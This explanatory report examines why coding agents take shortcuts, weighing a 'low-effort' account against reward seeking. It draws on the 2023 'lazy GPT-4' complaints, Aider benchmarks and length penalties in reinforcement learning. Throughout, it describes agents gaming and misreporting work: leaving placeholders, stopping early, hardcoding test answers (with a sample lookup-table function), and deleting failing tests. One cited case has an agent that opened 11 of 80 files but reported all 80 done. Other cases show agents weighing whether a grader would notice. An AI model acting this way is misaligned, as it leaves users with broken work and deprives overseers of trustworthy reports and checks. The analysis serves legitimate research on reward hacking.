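# The low-effort explanation for shortcuts by coding agents

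## What the low-effort explanation claims

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, both widely used, is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to complete a programming task. Coding agents finish a lot of useful work, but they also take shortcuts, meaning that they end a task without doing some of the work the user asked for. An agent may leave parts of a program unwritten, leave files unread, write code that returns whatever values the tests expect, or switch the tests off. According to the low-effort explanation, agents do all of this because they have learned to minimise work. Training and running costs reward short answers and early stopping, on this account, and models have picked up the habit. Some users were complaining of a "lazy" ChatGPT in 2023. The complaint matters more for agents, because they can run for hours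 with nobody watching.

### One task, four shortcuts

Suppose a user asks an agent to write a function, `to_seconds`, that converts durations such as "1h30m" to seconds, and then to use it to replace the old conversion code in twelve files. The function has to handle days, hours, minutes and seconds. The project has three tests: "1h30m" should give 5400, "2d" should give 172800, and "45s" should give 45.

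The agent might write the part for hours and minutes and leave a comment, "TODO: add days and seconds", where the rest belongs. That is placeholder code. Or it might write the whole function, update four of the twelve files and announce that the job is done, which is early stopping. It might also write this:

```python
def to_seconds(text):
    answers = {"1h30m": 5400, "2d": 172800, "45s": 45}
    return answers.get(text, 0)
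```

All three tests pass, but the function turns "2h" into zero. This is test hardcoding, where the code returns the values the tests expect instead of computing them. Finally, the agent might write a real function that gets days wrong, see the "2d" test fail, and delete that test. This is check disabling, which means deleting, skipping or weakening tests or other checks that would show the work is wrong.

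The placeholder and the eight untouched files are omissions, since they leave work out. The lookup table and the deleted test are cheating. The practical difference is that an omission leaves the checks as informative as they were, so the half-written function fails on "2d" and a search for the old code finds the eight files. After cheating, passing tests are very weak evidence that the code works.

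Shortcuts in either group can be reported honestly or dishonestly. In the Fortune article *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (2026), Beatrice Nolan relates a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix, and the agent opened only 11 but reported all 80 done, with a full write-up. The shortcut was an omission, which the agent then hid with a false report. An agent can also cheat and partly admit it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment built on a small temperature-conversion task in which one test contradicts the correct answer. One agent told the user that its function included "the repository's expected 100°C compatibility value". Only a careful reader could work out from this what the agent had done.

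### Tokens, rewards and tests

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Every token takes computing time, which the developer and usually the customer pay for. An agent uses many tokens because it reads files, issues commands, reads the results and writes out its reasoning. This reasoning, which the model writes before it answers or acts, is called the chain of thought. A model that reasons less or opens fewer files is cheaper to run.

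*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers train these models in stages. A model first learns to imitate text that people have written. It then goes through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which the developer adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Some of this training teaches the model to reason towards answers that a program can check, some teaches it to use tools and complete tasks, and some rewards it for answers that human raters approve of. In the last kind, the scoring is often done by a reward model, which is another model that has learned to predict the raters' judgments. In this report, "grader" means anything that scores or judges the work, whether a test suite, a reward model or a reviewing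 model.

For coding agents, the grader is often a set of tests. The agent attempts a task many times, a program runs the tests on each attempt, and training strengthens whatever the agent did in the attempts that passed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of cheating by leading coding models, observes that this method scales because it needs no human judgement. The researchers were building such training tasks and looked for ones that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, since a task with the same result every time teaches little. These tasks are near the limit of what the model can do honestly, so if the tests have a flaw that allows cheating, a cheat can earn reward where honest work would have failed.

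Tests are a stand-in for what the user wants. Joseph Rogero's 2026 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists passing tests as a proxy for working code and user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. It is possible because a proxy can differ from its purpose. The lookup table above is an example if the same three tests decide the reward.

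One countermeasure is to hide some of the tests from the agent. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, gives the agent a folder with the problem, a solution template, a file of visible test cases and a script that runs them. It holds out a random 30% of the original cases, up to ten, and does not tell the agent that they exist. A lookup table that covers only the visible cases will fail the held-out tests, but so will a genuine solution with a bug, so a failure is grounds for suspicion, not proof of a shortcut. Tests can also reject correct solutions. One *EvilGenie* problem has any number of mathematically valid answers, but its tests accept only one specific pair of numbers, so an agent has almost no way to pass without hardcoding.

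### The argument in four premises

With those pieces in place, the explanation comes out as an argument with four premises.

1. Training and running costs reward brevity and early stopping.
2. This pressure produces a general tendency to do less work.
3. Shortcuts are the low-effort option.
4. The tendency to do less work is what makes agents choose shortcuts.

The conclusion is that minimising work explains cheating as well as omission. "Choose", "minimise" and "lazy" are shorthand in this argument. Bengio makes the same point about his own vocabulary when he says that a system trained by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing whatever the training rewarded, whether or not it has inner experience.

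Premise 1 is about incentives, which can exist without affecting behaviour much. They can also act outside the model. If a product caps reasoning, a model may do less on that product without having learned to do less, and lifting the cap would fix the problem. The low-effort explanation requires a tendency that the model learned in training.

The argument depends on the word "general" in premise 2. A model could learn to give shorter answers in conversation and still open every file in a code base when a user asks it to. The tendency to save effort that it learned in one setting must therefore carry over to others, including those where the user has asked for thoroughness.

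Premise 3 is true by definition for omissions, since an agent that updates four files has done less than one that updates twelve. For cheating, it is a factual claim with some evidence behind it. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, found that attempted exploits used between 0.05 and 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs at the same task. None of those exploits earned any reward, though, so the figures cover only failed attempts at cheating. Several attempts also took 30 steps or more, which seems odd for an agent trying to save effort.

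The explanation depends most on premise 4, because it is a claim about causes and can be false even if the first three premises are true. A student who copies a sum from a neighbour saves some effort, but may have copied because the sum was too hard. Similarly, an agent could have a real tendency towards brevity and an easy cheat available, yet take the cheat for some other reason.

### The pure version and the pass-the-check version

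People who call agents lazy may mean either of two things. In the pure version of the explanation, the agent minimises work, whatever the result. In the pass-the-check version, the agent does the least work that the grader will accept as done.

To state the difference exactly, let *a* be a course of action, *c*(*a*) the work it takes (in tokens, say), and *p*(*a*) the agent's estimate of the probability that the grader will accept the result.

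- Pure version: the agent picks the *a* with the smallest *c*(*a*).
- Pass-the-check version: the agent picks the *a* with the smallest *c*(*a*) among those where *p*(*a*) is at least some threshold *t*.

The low-effort explanation is most fairly read as a claim that agents tend towards less work, and that other trained habits partly offset this tendency. The pure version, taken literally, predicts an agent that does nothing, since that takes the least effort. Even on the fairer reading, the tendency is towards placeholders and early stops. It doesn't explain why the agent would open the test file, copy out three expected values and build a table from them, when a one-line placeholder would have taken less work.

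The pass-the-check version does explain why an agent would write the table. A placeholder would fail the "2d" test, while the table passes all three tests and is shorter than a real parser. This version also predicts that agents will behave well when the tests are thorough and the agent cannot see all of them, because writing the function is then usually the way to pass that takes the least effort.

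The temperature-conversion task in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* separates the two explanations more sharply, because the honest solution only has to multiply by 9/5 and add 32. An agent that adds a special case for 100°C has written more code than the task needed. The need to satisfy a faulty test can explain the extra line, but a pull towards less work cannot.

Yuqian Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, describes what looks like the pass-the-check version. While training and evaluating large agents, Fu saw one reason in its chain of thought about which tests the evaluation would probably run. It then wrote a couple of easy tests and declared the task done as soon as they passed, although it hadn't covered the edge cases or met the real requirement. On office-type tasks, the agent similarly guessed roughly what the user expected and,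 after very few steps, delivered something that only just met that expectation.

The conditional form covers more cases, but it adds a second aim to saving effort, which is getting the grader to accept the result. In cases of cheating, that second aim explains much of the behavior. An agent that ignores effort and picks the *a* with the highest *p*(*a*) will also write the lookup table when it cannot get the real function right. This is close to reward seeking, which means forming a picture of the grader and acting on what it is believed to reward, with or without a loophole. The two accounts make the same prediction whenever cheating is both the easiest and the surest way to pass. They differ when an agent goes to great trouble to cheat even though an honest solution would have taken less effort and stood a good chance of passing, because saving effort cannot explain that choice.

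The pure version is a distinctive claim about laziness, but it covers only the omissions. The pass-the-check version also covers the cheating, but it requires evidence that agents take shortcuts partly to save effort, and not only to get their work accepted.

### Who holds the view

The best-known statements come from Nolan's July 2026 article. Bengio told her that one side effect of misalignment, the gap between what a model does and what its designers or users intended, is "a sort of 'laziness' known as reward hacking", in which models take the easiest route despite the rules. For example, he said, a model told not to fabricate research results may do so anyway if that is easier and more efficient, and then cover it up. He attributed this behavior to developers training models to solve problems without too much computing, "for obvious economic reasons", an implicit goal that can conflict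 with what the user asked for.

Together these remarks touch on all four premises and extend the explanation to cheating. But Bengio was speaking to a reporter, and he offered no evidence there that the economy in training causes the fabrication. In his own post two months later, he instead emphasizes goal-seeking. He describes trained models as systems that search for the actions most likely to achieve their goals, and he advises anyone who wants to predict them to ask what a rational goal-seeker would do. In the notation above, this account is based on *p*(*a*).

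Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist who works on agents at Amazon, gave Nolan a more specific history. Human reviewers tended to favour longer answers because they look more thorough, so models learned to write more for better ratings. Long answers are expensive, so developers added an incentive to be concise. Singhal said that when this incentive is too strong, models quietly start to do less than users asked. His account supports premises 1 and 2 for omitted work, but it doesn't address hardcoded tests. It also implies that human ratings alone pushed models towards longer answers, so the low-effort explanation depends on developers later overcorrecting.

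*How AI may become deceitful, sycophantic... and lazy* (titotal, 2025), an essay by a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, makes an earlier and fuller argument. It uses "laziness" to mean cutting corners and hitting performance targets with low-effort cheats. The pressure comes from the market as much as from the training reward, because a company choosing between two models that seem equally good at coding will drop the one that costs twice as much to train and takes twice as long to respond. The essay compares this to a researcher who breeds mice for maze-solving but can only time how long the cheese lasts. Mice that squeeze through weak spots in the walls will win, and if the researcher blocks one gap, they will use the next. A mouse that stayed in its corner would save even more energy, but it would never reach the cheese and the researcher would not keep it, so the analogy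 supports only the pass-the-check version of the explanation.

Ryan Greenblatt accepts part of the explanation but does not apply it to cheating. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he reports from his own heavy use of Anthropic's models that they often stop early and claim to have finished. He thinks this fits a habit from training, where finishing sooner brought some reward or continuing brought some risk. One possible cause he names is a length penalty, a term in the training reward that lowers the score of longer outputs. Another is the chance that a long run would hit the limit on how much text the model can handle and fail. He discusses cheating separately, and his overall diagnosis centers on looking successful, with effort playing a minor part.

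### The rival explanations

Several other accounts compete with low effort, above all for the cheating.

- Inability: the agent cheats because honest work has failed. *Coding or Cheating?* found that models typically start with an honest attempt and search the project's history for the answer once that stalls.
- Reward seeking: training has taught the model to work out what the grader rewards and to supply it. OpenAI reports that several leading models, during training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted without any special prompting.
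- Apparent-success-seeking, Greenblatt's term: the model tries to appear to have done well, at the expense of other aims.
- Desperation: an internal state tied to failure tips the model into cheating. *Breaking Bad* (2026) changed the rate of cheating by strengthening or weakening activity inside a model that corresponds to desperation or to a task going badly.
- Knowing rule-breaking: the agent represents the act as forbidden and weighs the chance of discovery. In about a third of the cheating episodes in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.
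- Evaluation awareness: the agent has recognised an artificial test and behaves differently because of it. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of cheating by agents, found that they still cheat when they suspect that the test is of their honesty.

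## The "lazy" GPT-4 reports of late 2023

The complaints of 2023 were mostly about single chatbot answers, but they are worth examining because several people tried to measure, explain or fix the behaviour at the time.

### The complaints and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI released the first preview of GPT-4 Turbo at its developer conference in November 2023, as CIO Dive reports. The new model was cheaper than GPT-4 and could take in far more text at once. It also did well on an early benchmark from Aider, an open-source tool for editing code by chatting with a language model. According to Aider's *Code editing benchmarks for OpenAI’s “1106” models*, GPT-4 Turbo solved 53% of the 133 small Python exercises on the first try, compared with 46–47% for earlier versions of GPT-4, and ran at least twice as fast as the June version.

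By the end of the month, users were complaining. Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting 'lazy'* (2023) collected several of their posts. Rohit Krishnan wrote that GPT-4 had refused to convert a file because it was too long, and had given him only the first three lines of a table when he wanted all of it. Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked for the game Pong and got code full of placeholders and to-do notes, which kept appearing after he told the chatbot to stop. According to Science Times (2023), the chatbot told another user to fill in the remaining data.

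Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, came closest to a before-and-after comparison. He repeated a series of data analyses he had run in July and found that GPT-4 could still identify what needed to be done but kept telling him to do it. For example, it explained how to fix his code instead of fixing it. Mollick called his testing anecdotal.

OpenAI replied on 8 December, in posts that Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduces. It said it had not updated the model since 11 November, the change "certainly isn't intentional", and it was looking into a fix. It added that the problem might affect only some prompts, and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice such patterns. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* summarises further posts, in which OpenAI said that two training runs on the same data can produce models that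 differ noticeably in writing style and in how they refuse requests.

If the statement is accurate, the model that annoyed Krishnan and Mollick on 28 November was the same one that OpenAI had been running two weeks earlier. But GPT-4 Turbo came out a few days before 11 November, so the statement does not rule out a difference between it and the model it replaced. The statement also covers only the model, and ChatGPT adds its own instructions to each conversation. Mollick wondered whether OpenAI had changed these instructions or whether its servers were overloaded. He had noticed that the mobile app used different instructions, which led to "shorter and more to-the-point answers".

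GPT-4 Turbo may have made omissions more common, but GPT-4 was already leaving work out before Turbo was released. *Towards Autonomous Hypothesis Verification via Language Models with Minimal Guidance* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to write code to test a hypothesis. In runs from early September 2023, some of that code had an ellipsis where a list of prompts should have been. One function that was supposed to query a language model instead returned the words "Placeholder response". Elsewhere, GPT-4 described the necessary steps in comments without writing code for them.

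### The winter-break hypothesis

The explanation that got the most attention came from a ChatGPT user named Mike Swoopskee, who suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year. The model would need the date for this to work, and products often supply it in the system prompt, the block of instructions before the user's first message.

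Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo. He gave it one coding task, to implement a piece of machine learning without libraries. He used two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December, and collected 477 answers for each. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, about 5% shorter. He compared the averages with a t-test and got a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, which means that if the month made no difference, a gap that large would turn up less than once in four million tries.

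Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, could not reproduce the result. In a post quoted by Science Times, he reported a second failed attempt with a sample of 240. He also objected to the t-test because the lengths of the answers were not normally distributed. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that he then ran a test suited to such data and again found no difference. He concluded that ChatGPT had no seasonal disorder.

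The objection to the t-test is weaker than it sounds, because with 477 answers in each group, the averages will be close to normally distributed even if the individual answers are not. The failed replication is more damaging. Lynch's p-value corresponds to a gap of about 5.2 standard errors. The gap was 212 characters, so one standard error was about 212 / 5.2 ≈ 41 characters, and the standard deviation of a single answer was about 41 × √(477/2) ≈ 630 characters. A test with 240 answers per month would detect a real effect of that size about 95% of the time, or roughly 75% of the time if Arawjo's 240 was the total for both months. His result is therefore good evidence against a general effect of the size Lynch found, though it doesn't exclude a smaller one.

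Matei Zaharia, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written a study that summer on changes in GPT-4's behaviour, told CIO Dive that text written in December might be less detailed than text written in May. He also thought the difference was small enough to be chance. But chance is a poor explanation for a p-value as low as Lynch's. More likely, changing the date did shift the answers to this one prompt, for reasons unrelated to winter.

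Later research shows how that can happen. *Dating the Model* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on multiple-choice questions on each day from 3 to 9 December 2025, and its accuracy varied by up to 4% on one set of questions, though all seven dates fall in the same season. OpenAI's servers supplied the date, so something else on them could also have changed from day to day. The study also ran a smaller model, Llama 3.1, with every date in 2024. The date affected the first words of the model's reasoning, and these small differences led to different arguments and answers. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that the part of the date that matters differs from model to model. In one of its pilots, a software upgrade changed 10 of 32 answers even with the date held fixed.

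Lynch's comparison of one May prompt with one December prompt cannot separate the effect of the season from this kind of sensitivity. That would take many dates in each month and more than one task. His result would not explain the complaints anyway, because they were about incomplete answers, such as three lines of a table, and an answer that is 5% shorter can still be complete. If the hypothesis were true, it would be an alternative to the low-effort explanation, because the model would have learned the habit by imitating people who write less in December, not from a reward for brevity.

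### Aider's laziness benchmark

Aider's developer, Paul Gauthier, measured the missing code directly. GPT-4 Turbo left code out on only two or three of the 133 small exercises, typically the longest ones, so he built a benchmark out of long files. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes how a script searched nine popular open-source Python projects for large classes (bundles of related functions, called methods) and picked out 89 methods that a programmer could move out of their class without rewriting them. In each task, the model has to turn one such method into a stand-alone function. This is essentially a long cut-and-paste job, but the model has to write out all the code.

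To pass, the edited file must be valid Python and contain the new function. That function must have about as many syntax elements as the old method did, and the class must have shrunk by about the same amount. A model that writes "…include original method body…" in place of the code fails the size check. Gauthier describes the scoring as a basic sanity check, not a rigorous test that the edit is correct.

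He ran the benchmark with two edit formats. In the older one, which aider calls SEARCH/REPLACE, the model quotes a block of existing code and writes its replacement. The other is the unified diff, which the version-control program git uses to show changes, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% with SEARCH/REPLACE and left lazy comments in 12 of the 89 tasks. With unified diffs, it scored 61% and left lazy comments in 4 tasks.

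Gauthier guesses that a diff looks like data for a program, so the model is less inclined to leave the informal notes it might leave for a person. Scores in both formats fell when he added the emotional appeals then in circulation, in which the user claims to be blind, to have no hands and to be traumatised by truncated code, and offers a $2,000 tip.

The score is a less direct measure of laziness than the benchmark's name suggests. GPT-4 Turbo scored 20%, failing about 71 tasks, and lazy comments can account for at most 12 of those failures. With unified diffs, the model solved about 36 more tasks, but lazy comments disappeared from only 8. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, probably edits that aider could apply correctly. The counts of lazy comments are better evidence about omission, and they show that changing the format could remove two thirds of the placeholders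 without changing the model.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 could not read 28% of the benchmark's files because they were too long. It still scored 26% with SEARCH/REPLACE, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo, and 59% with unified diffs, nearly level with GPT-4 Turbo. The older model therefore did better in both formats on the files it could read. This is some evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was worse at long edits, although the files that only GPT-4 Turbo could read were also the longest and perhaps the hardest.

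### The January fix

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) says that the model completes tasks such as code generation more thoroughly and "is intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", meaning cases where the model doesn't complete a task. The announcement doesn't explain what caused the problem or what OpenAI changed.

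Gauthier ran his benchmark on the new version and titled his report *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*. The January model did better than the November model with SEARCH/REPLACE but worse with unified diffs. A third version followed in April, and Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) calls it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models by a significant margin. The table combines figures from these reports with later ones from Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*, which uses the same 89 tasks.

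| Model | SEARCH/REPLACE | Unified diff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 26% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 20% | 61% (50.6% on the leaderboard) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | above the November model | 33.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, April 2024 | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 64.0% | no score |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 92.1% | no score |

The November model's two scores for the same format are about ten points apart, so small differences in the table mean little. The drop to 33.7% in January is larger than that. Badly formatted edits don't explain it, since on the leaderboard the January model followed the format more often than the November model did (47.2% of tasks against 39.3%). These scores don't show that OpenAI's fix failed in ChatGPT, where people were not asking for diffs. But the one systematic test of the fix outside the company gave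 a mixed result at best.

### What might have caused it

A difference between the models has the most evidence, though not much. The complaints peaked within a few weeks of the release, Mollick's old analyses went worse than they had in July, and the older GPT-4 did better on the long files it could read. Aider and Lynch both used the model directly rather than through ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's own instructions cannot have caused the placeholders that aider counted. The September placeholders and the good results on short exercises are evidence against a difference between the models. OpenAI's remark about training runs also leaves open the possibility that the new model came out this way by accident.

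The low-effort explanation is correct here only if OpenAI had trained the new model to be brief and overdid it. The Amazon scientist Aditya Singhal's history of the problem would lead one to expect this, but no one produced evidence for it at the time, and OpenAI did not describe its training in enough detail for outsiders to check. Two years later, *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) still offered the idea only as a hypothesis about why models omit things.

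The argument that serving costs explained the laziness rested on OpenAI's motive to save money. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* quotes a column by Louise Matsakis, who pointed out that a lazier chatbot saves OpenAI money and reduces the load on its systems. An outside estimate put the cost of running ChatGPT at nearly $700,000 a day. The Decoder reported a related conjecture that OpenAI had made GPT-4 Turbo cheaper to run by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), and that the model had lost some coding ability as a result. GPT-4 Turbo's speed and lower price are consistent with a cheaper model, but they don't show that making it cheaper caused the omissions. It also isn't clear that the omissions saved money. Mollick complained that one step had become many, and each extra request costs money to answer.

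Limits on output length don't explain the placeholders well. Most models at the time could return no more than about 4,000 tokens in one response. Aider's *Sonnet is the opposite of lazy* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote so much code that the limit cut it off mid-stream. When aider let it continue across several responses, its score on the refactoring tasks rose from 55.1% to 64.0%. By contrast, a model that leaves a placeholder writes a comment where the code should be and carries on. Lynch's answers, at a little over 4,000 characters, were also far below the limit, since a token usually covers several characters. The limit could have had an indirect effect if training had taught the model to stay well under it, but that is conjecture too.

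Finally, users may have been noticing more flaws. Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, had suggested in July that heavy users start to see problems they had previously missed. Closer attention could explain some of the complaints, especially since the press was spreading examples and GPT-4 had been writing placeholders since at least September. It cannot explain the placeholders, which aider counted in the model's output.

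The episode is good evidence that a leading model left out work that users had asked for, but it doesn't establish the cause. It offers a plausible motive for premise 1 of the low-effort argument, but no documented training incentive. The aider results fit poorly with premise 2, a general tendency to do less, because the same model wrote placeholders three times as often in one editing format as in the other. A general tendency could still exist, but the format would have to override much of it.

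The reports all described GPT-4 leaving work out. None described it hardcoding test results or disabling a check, but it had little opportunity to do either, since most of these users were asking a chatbot for text or code and had no test suite for it to pass. The omissions were mostly visible. A comment such as "implement method here" shows the user exactly what is missing, whereas the agent in Russell's story hid its unread files with a false report. Visible omissions fit the pure version of the explanation better than the pass-the-check version, at least if the user counts as the grader, because users noticed the gaps at once and did not accept the work.

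## How training can reward short answers and early stopping

Premise 1 of the low-effort argument is that both training and the cost of running models reward short answers and early stopping. The chatbots of 2023 provided evidence against the claim about training. Developers tuned those models on preferences between answers, which made the answers longer.

### Preference training favoured longer answers

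In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues measured the effect of such preference training on small Llama models, using three sets of comparisons between pairs of answers. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions, and from 59 to 94 in conversation.

To measure how much of the improvement came from length alone, the researchers grouped the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared reward scores within each bin before and after training. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the rise in reward remained for general questions, 27% for conversation and 53% for technical questions. They also tried training without the reward model, rewarding only closeness to a target length somewhat above the model's usual one. On general questions, automated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's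 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary preference training. The judges may have been biased toward long answers, so these win rates don't show that the longer answers were better.

Subtracting a penalty for length did not work well. In two of the three settings, training with the penalty did not raise the reward. In conversation, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, still longer than the 59 before training. There, the judges preferred the penalised model's answers to the unpenalised model's only 44% of the time.

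Preference training on its own would therefore teach a coding agent to write too much. Aditya Singhal allows for this in his history of the problem, and premise 1 depends on the later corrections he describes.

The corrections became more urgent with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought. Their graders usually check only the final answer, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000. The reasoning grew to thousands of tokens, and developers paid for all of them.

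### Four ways that length enters training

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published an explicit length reward for its reasoning model Kimi k1.5. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, explain that the model's responses lengthened during reinforcement learning. Performance improved, but long reasoning was costly both in training and in use, and people often didn't like it. For each problem the model writes several answers, and each answer gets a length score:

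`s = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)`

The shortest answer in the group gets a length score of +0.5 and the longest gets −0.5. If a wrong answer has a positive score, that score becomes zero, and all other scores stay the same. The developers then multiply the score by a weight and add it to the reward for correctness.

The length penalty shortens both correct and wrong answers. It gives no bonus for short wrong answers, but it can still weakly favour them. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the longest ones score below the rest, so training moves the model away from them. Du and colleagues also found that the penalty could slow learning early on, so they trained without it first and added it later.

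*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a penalty that applies only to very long outputs. An answer of up to 16,384 tokens gets no penalty. Over the next 4,096 tokens the penalty grows linearly from 0 to −1, and it stays at −1 beyond that. Correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1 before the penalty, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, ends up with 0.5. The penalty applies to correct and wrong answers alike, but it gives the model no reason to shorten an answer already under 16,384 tokens. When the researchers added the penalty to their training recipe, the score on a set of hard competition math problems rose from 38 to 41.

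Target-length training puts the desired length into the prompt. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each problem, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Their first reward was

`reward = correct − 0.0003 × |target − length|`

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3. This pulls correct and wrong answers alike towards the target, so it lengthens some and shortens others. A second reward treats the target as a maximum. It multiplies correctness by a factor that rises as the answer gets shorter, so a wrong answer earns zero at any length and only correct answers have a reason to shrink.

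The model trained with the first reward scored about 1% below the same model trained without length control, and the model trained with the second matched it. Such a model has learned to adjust its effort to an instruction, much as a product's effort setting would require, which is different from learning to do less. But the second reward favours brevity even within the limit. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training that commercial model with the first reward for about 300 steps and then the second for about 100 more, to cut reasoning where possible.

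Length can also affect training by accident. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning method, the model writes a group of answers to each question. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The original version of GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length.

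Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified the side effect in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Suppose two correct answers, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, both have an advantage of +1. Each token gets a push of 0.01 in the short answer but only 0.001 in the long one, so the model moves towards the short answer faster. If two wrong answers of the same lengths have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages the short answer more strongly. As a result, correct answers get shorter and wrong answers get longer.

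Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected method, Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. With this method, wrong answers did not keep getting longer during training. The researchers also found the division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, so the bias was probably widespread. The bias gives little support to the low-effort explanation, because it most strongly discourages short failures, such as an agent updating four of twelve files and stopping.

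### What the penalties do to accuracy

A length penalty can remove wasted words or useful reasoning. The simplest design subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token, whether or not the answer is correct. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports training a one-billion-parameter Llama model with such a penalty, set at 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, the model's average answer to grade-school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

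This change raised the average reward from about 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147 at the start to 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209 at the end. The drop in accuracy lowered the reward by 0.18, but using fewer tokens raised it by 0.25. We should therefore expect a badly set penalty to produce a model that gets more problems wrong because it stops thinking too soon.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, followed the decline over a longer period. They trained a small Qwen model for 1,200 steps with a bonus for short correct answers. In three of the five runs, they also applied a length term to wrong answers, with a weight β of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. At the start, the model solved 88.8% of a set of competition problems and used 5,553 tokens on average. Those three runs all collapsed, as did one of the other two. By the end, the collapsed runs had accuracies of 60–66% and used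 fewer than 1,500 tokens. The remaining run scored 84.4% with 2,255 tokens.

The researchers conclude that any length penalty on wrong answers, however small, makes collapse almost certain. Their explanation is that when every answer in a group is wrong, only length distinguishes the answers, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns tiny differences in length into large updates. The mechanism is plausible, but these five runs are weak evidence for it. Even if β made no difference, there would be a two-in-five chance that the one surviving run was a run without the extra term. The formula printed for the runs is also puzzling, because it penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, while the explanation assumes the opposite. Lee and colleagues report a similar pattern across eleven reward designs, which is stronger evidence.

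By step 400, the collapsed runs had shortened their answers by 30–50% and lost at most two percentage points of accuracy. The large losses in accuracy came later, as the answers kept shrinking. The model seems to have dropped unnecessary text first and necessary reasoning later. A moderate penalty can therefore shorten a model's answers without removing the reasoning it needs, and only the later stage resembles laziness.

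Several other designs try to keep training from reaching that stage. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) notes that simply mixing a length penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance. *HMPO* (2026) warns that a model can exploit such a penalty with very short, wrong answers, and its own reward credits only answers that are both correct and concise. *LACONIC* (2026) adjusts the strength of the penalty during training to keep the average length near a chosen budget, and it largely preserves the reward for correctness. Lee and colleagues got a similar result by rewarding brevity only in correct answers and easing the pressure whenever accuracy dropped. Their model used 62% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy.

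Most of these experiments used small models on maths problems, where stopping early means writing too little before the answer. A coding agent can also stop early by opening fewer files, running fewer commands or ending the task.

### Length penalties for coding agents

The most direct public evidence for premise 1 in a widely used coding agent comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent called Composer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the length penalty used in training:

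`C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))`

Here *x* is a weighted sum of the number of tokens in the agent's thinking, tool calls and final message, the number of tokens the tools return, the number of tool calls, and the number of turns. The constants *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. One more unit of *x* adds (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*) to the penalty, and this amount shrinks as the run gets longer. With invented values of *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, an extra unit adds 1 at the start and 0.1 at *x* = 99. Cursor wanted the agent to be quick on easy requests and think longer about hard ones. It found that the agent learned efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once.

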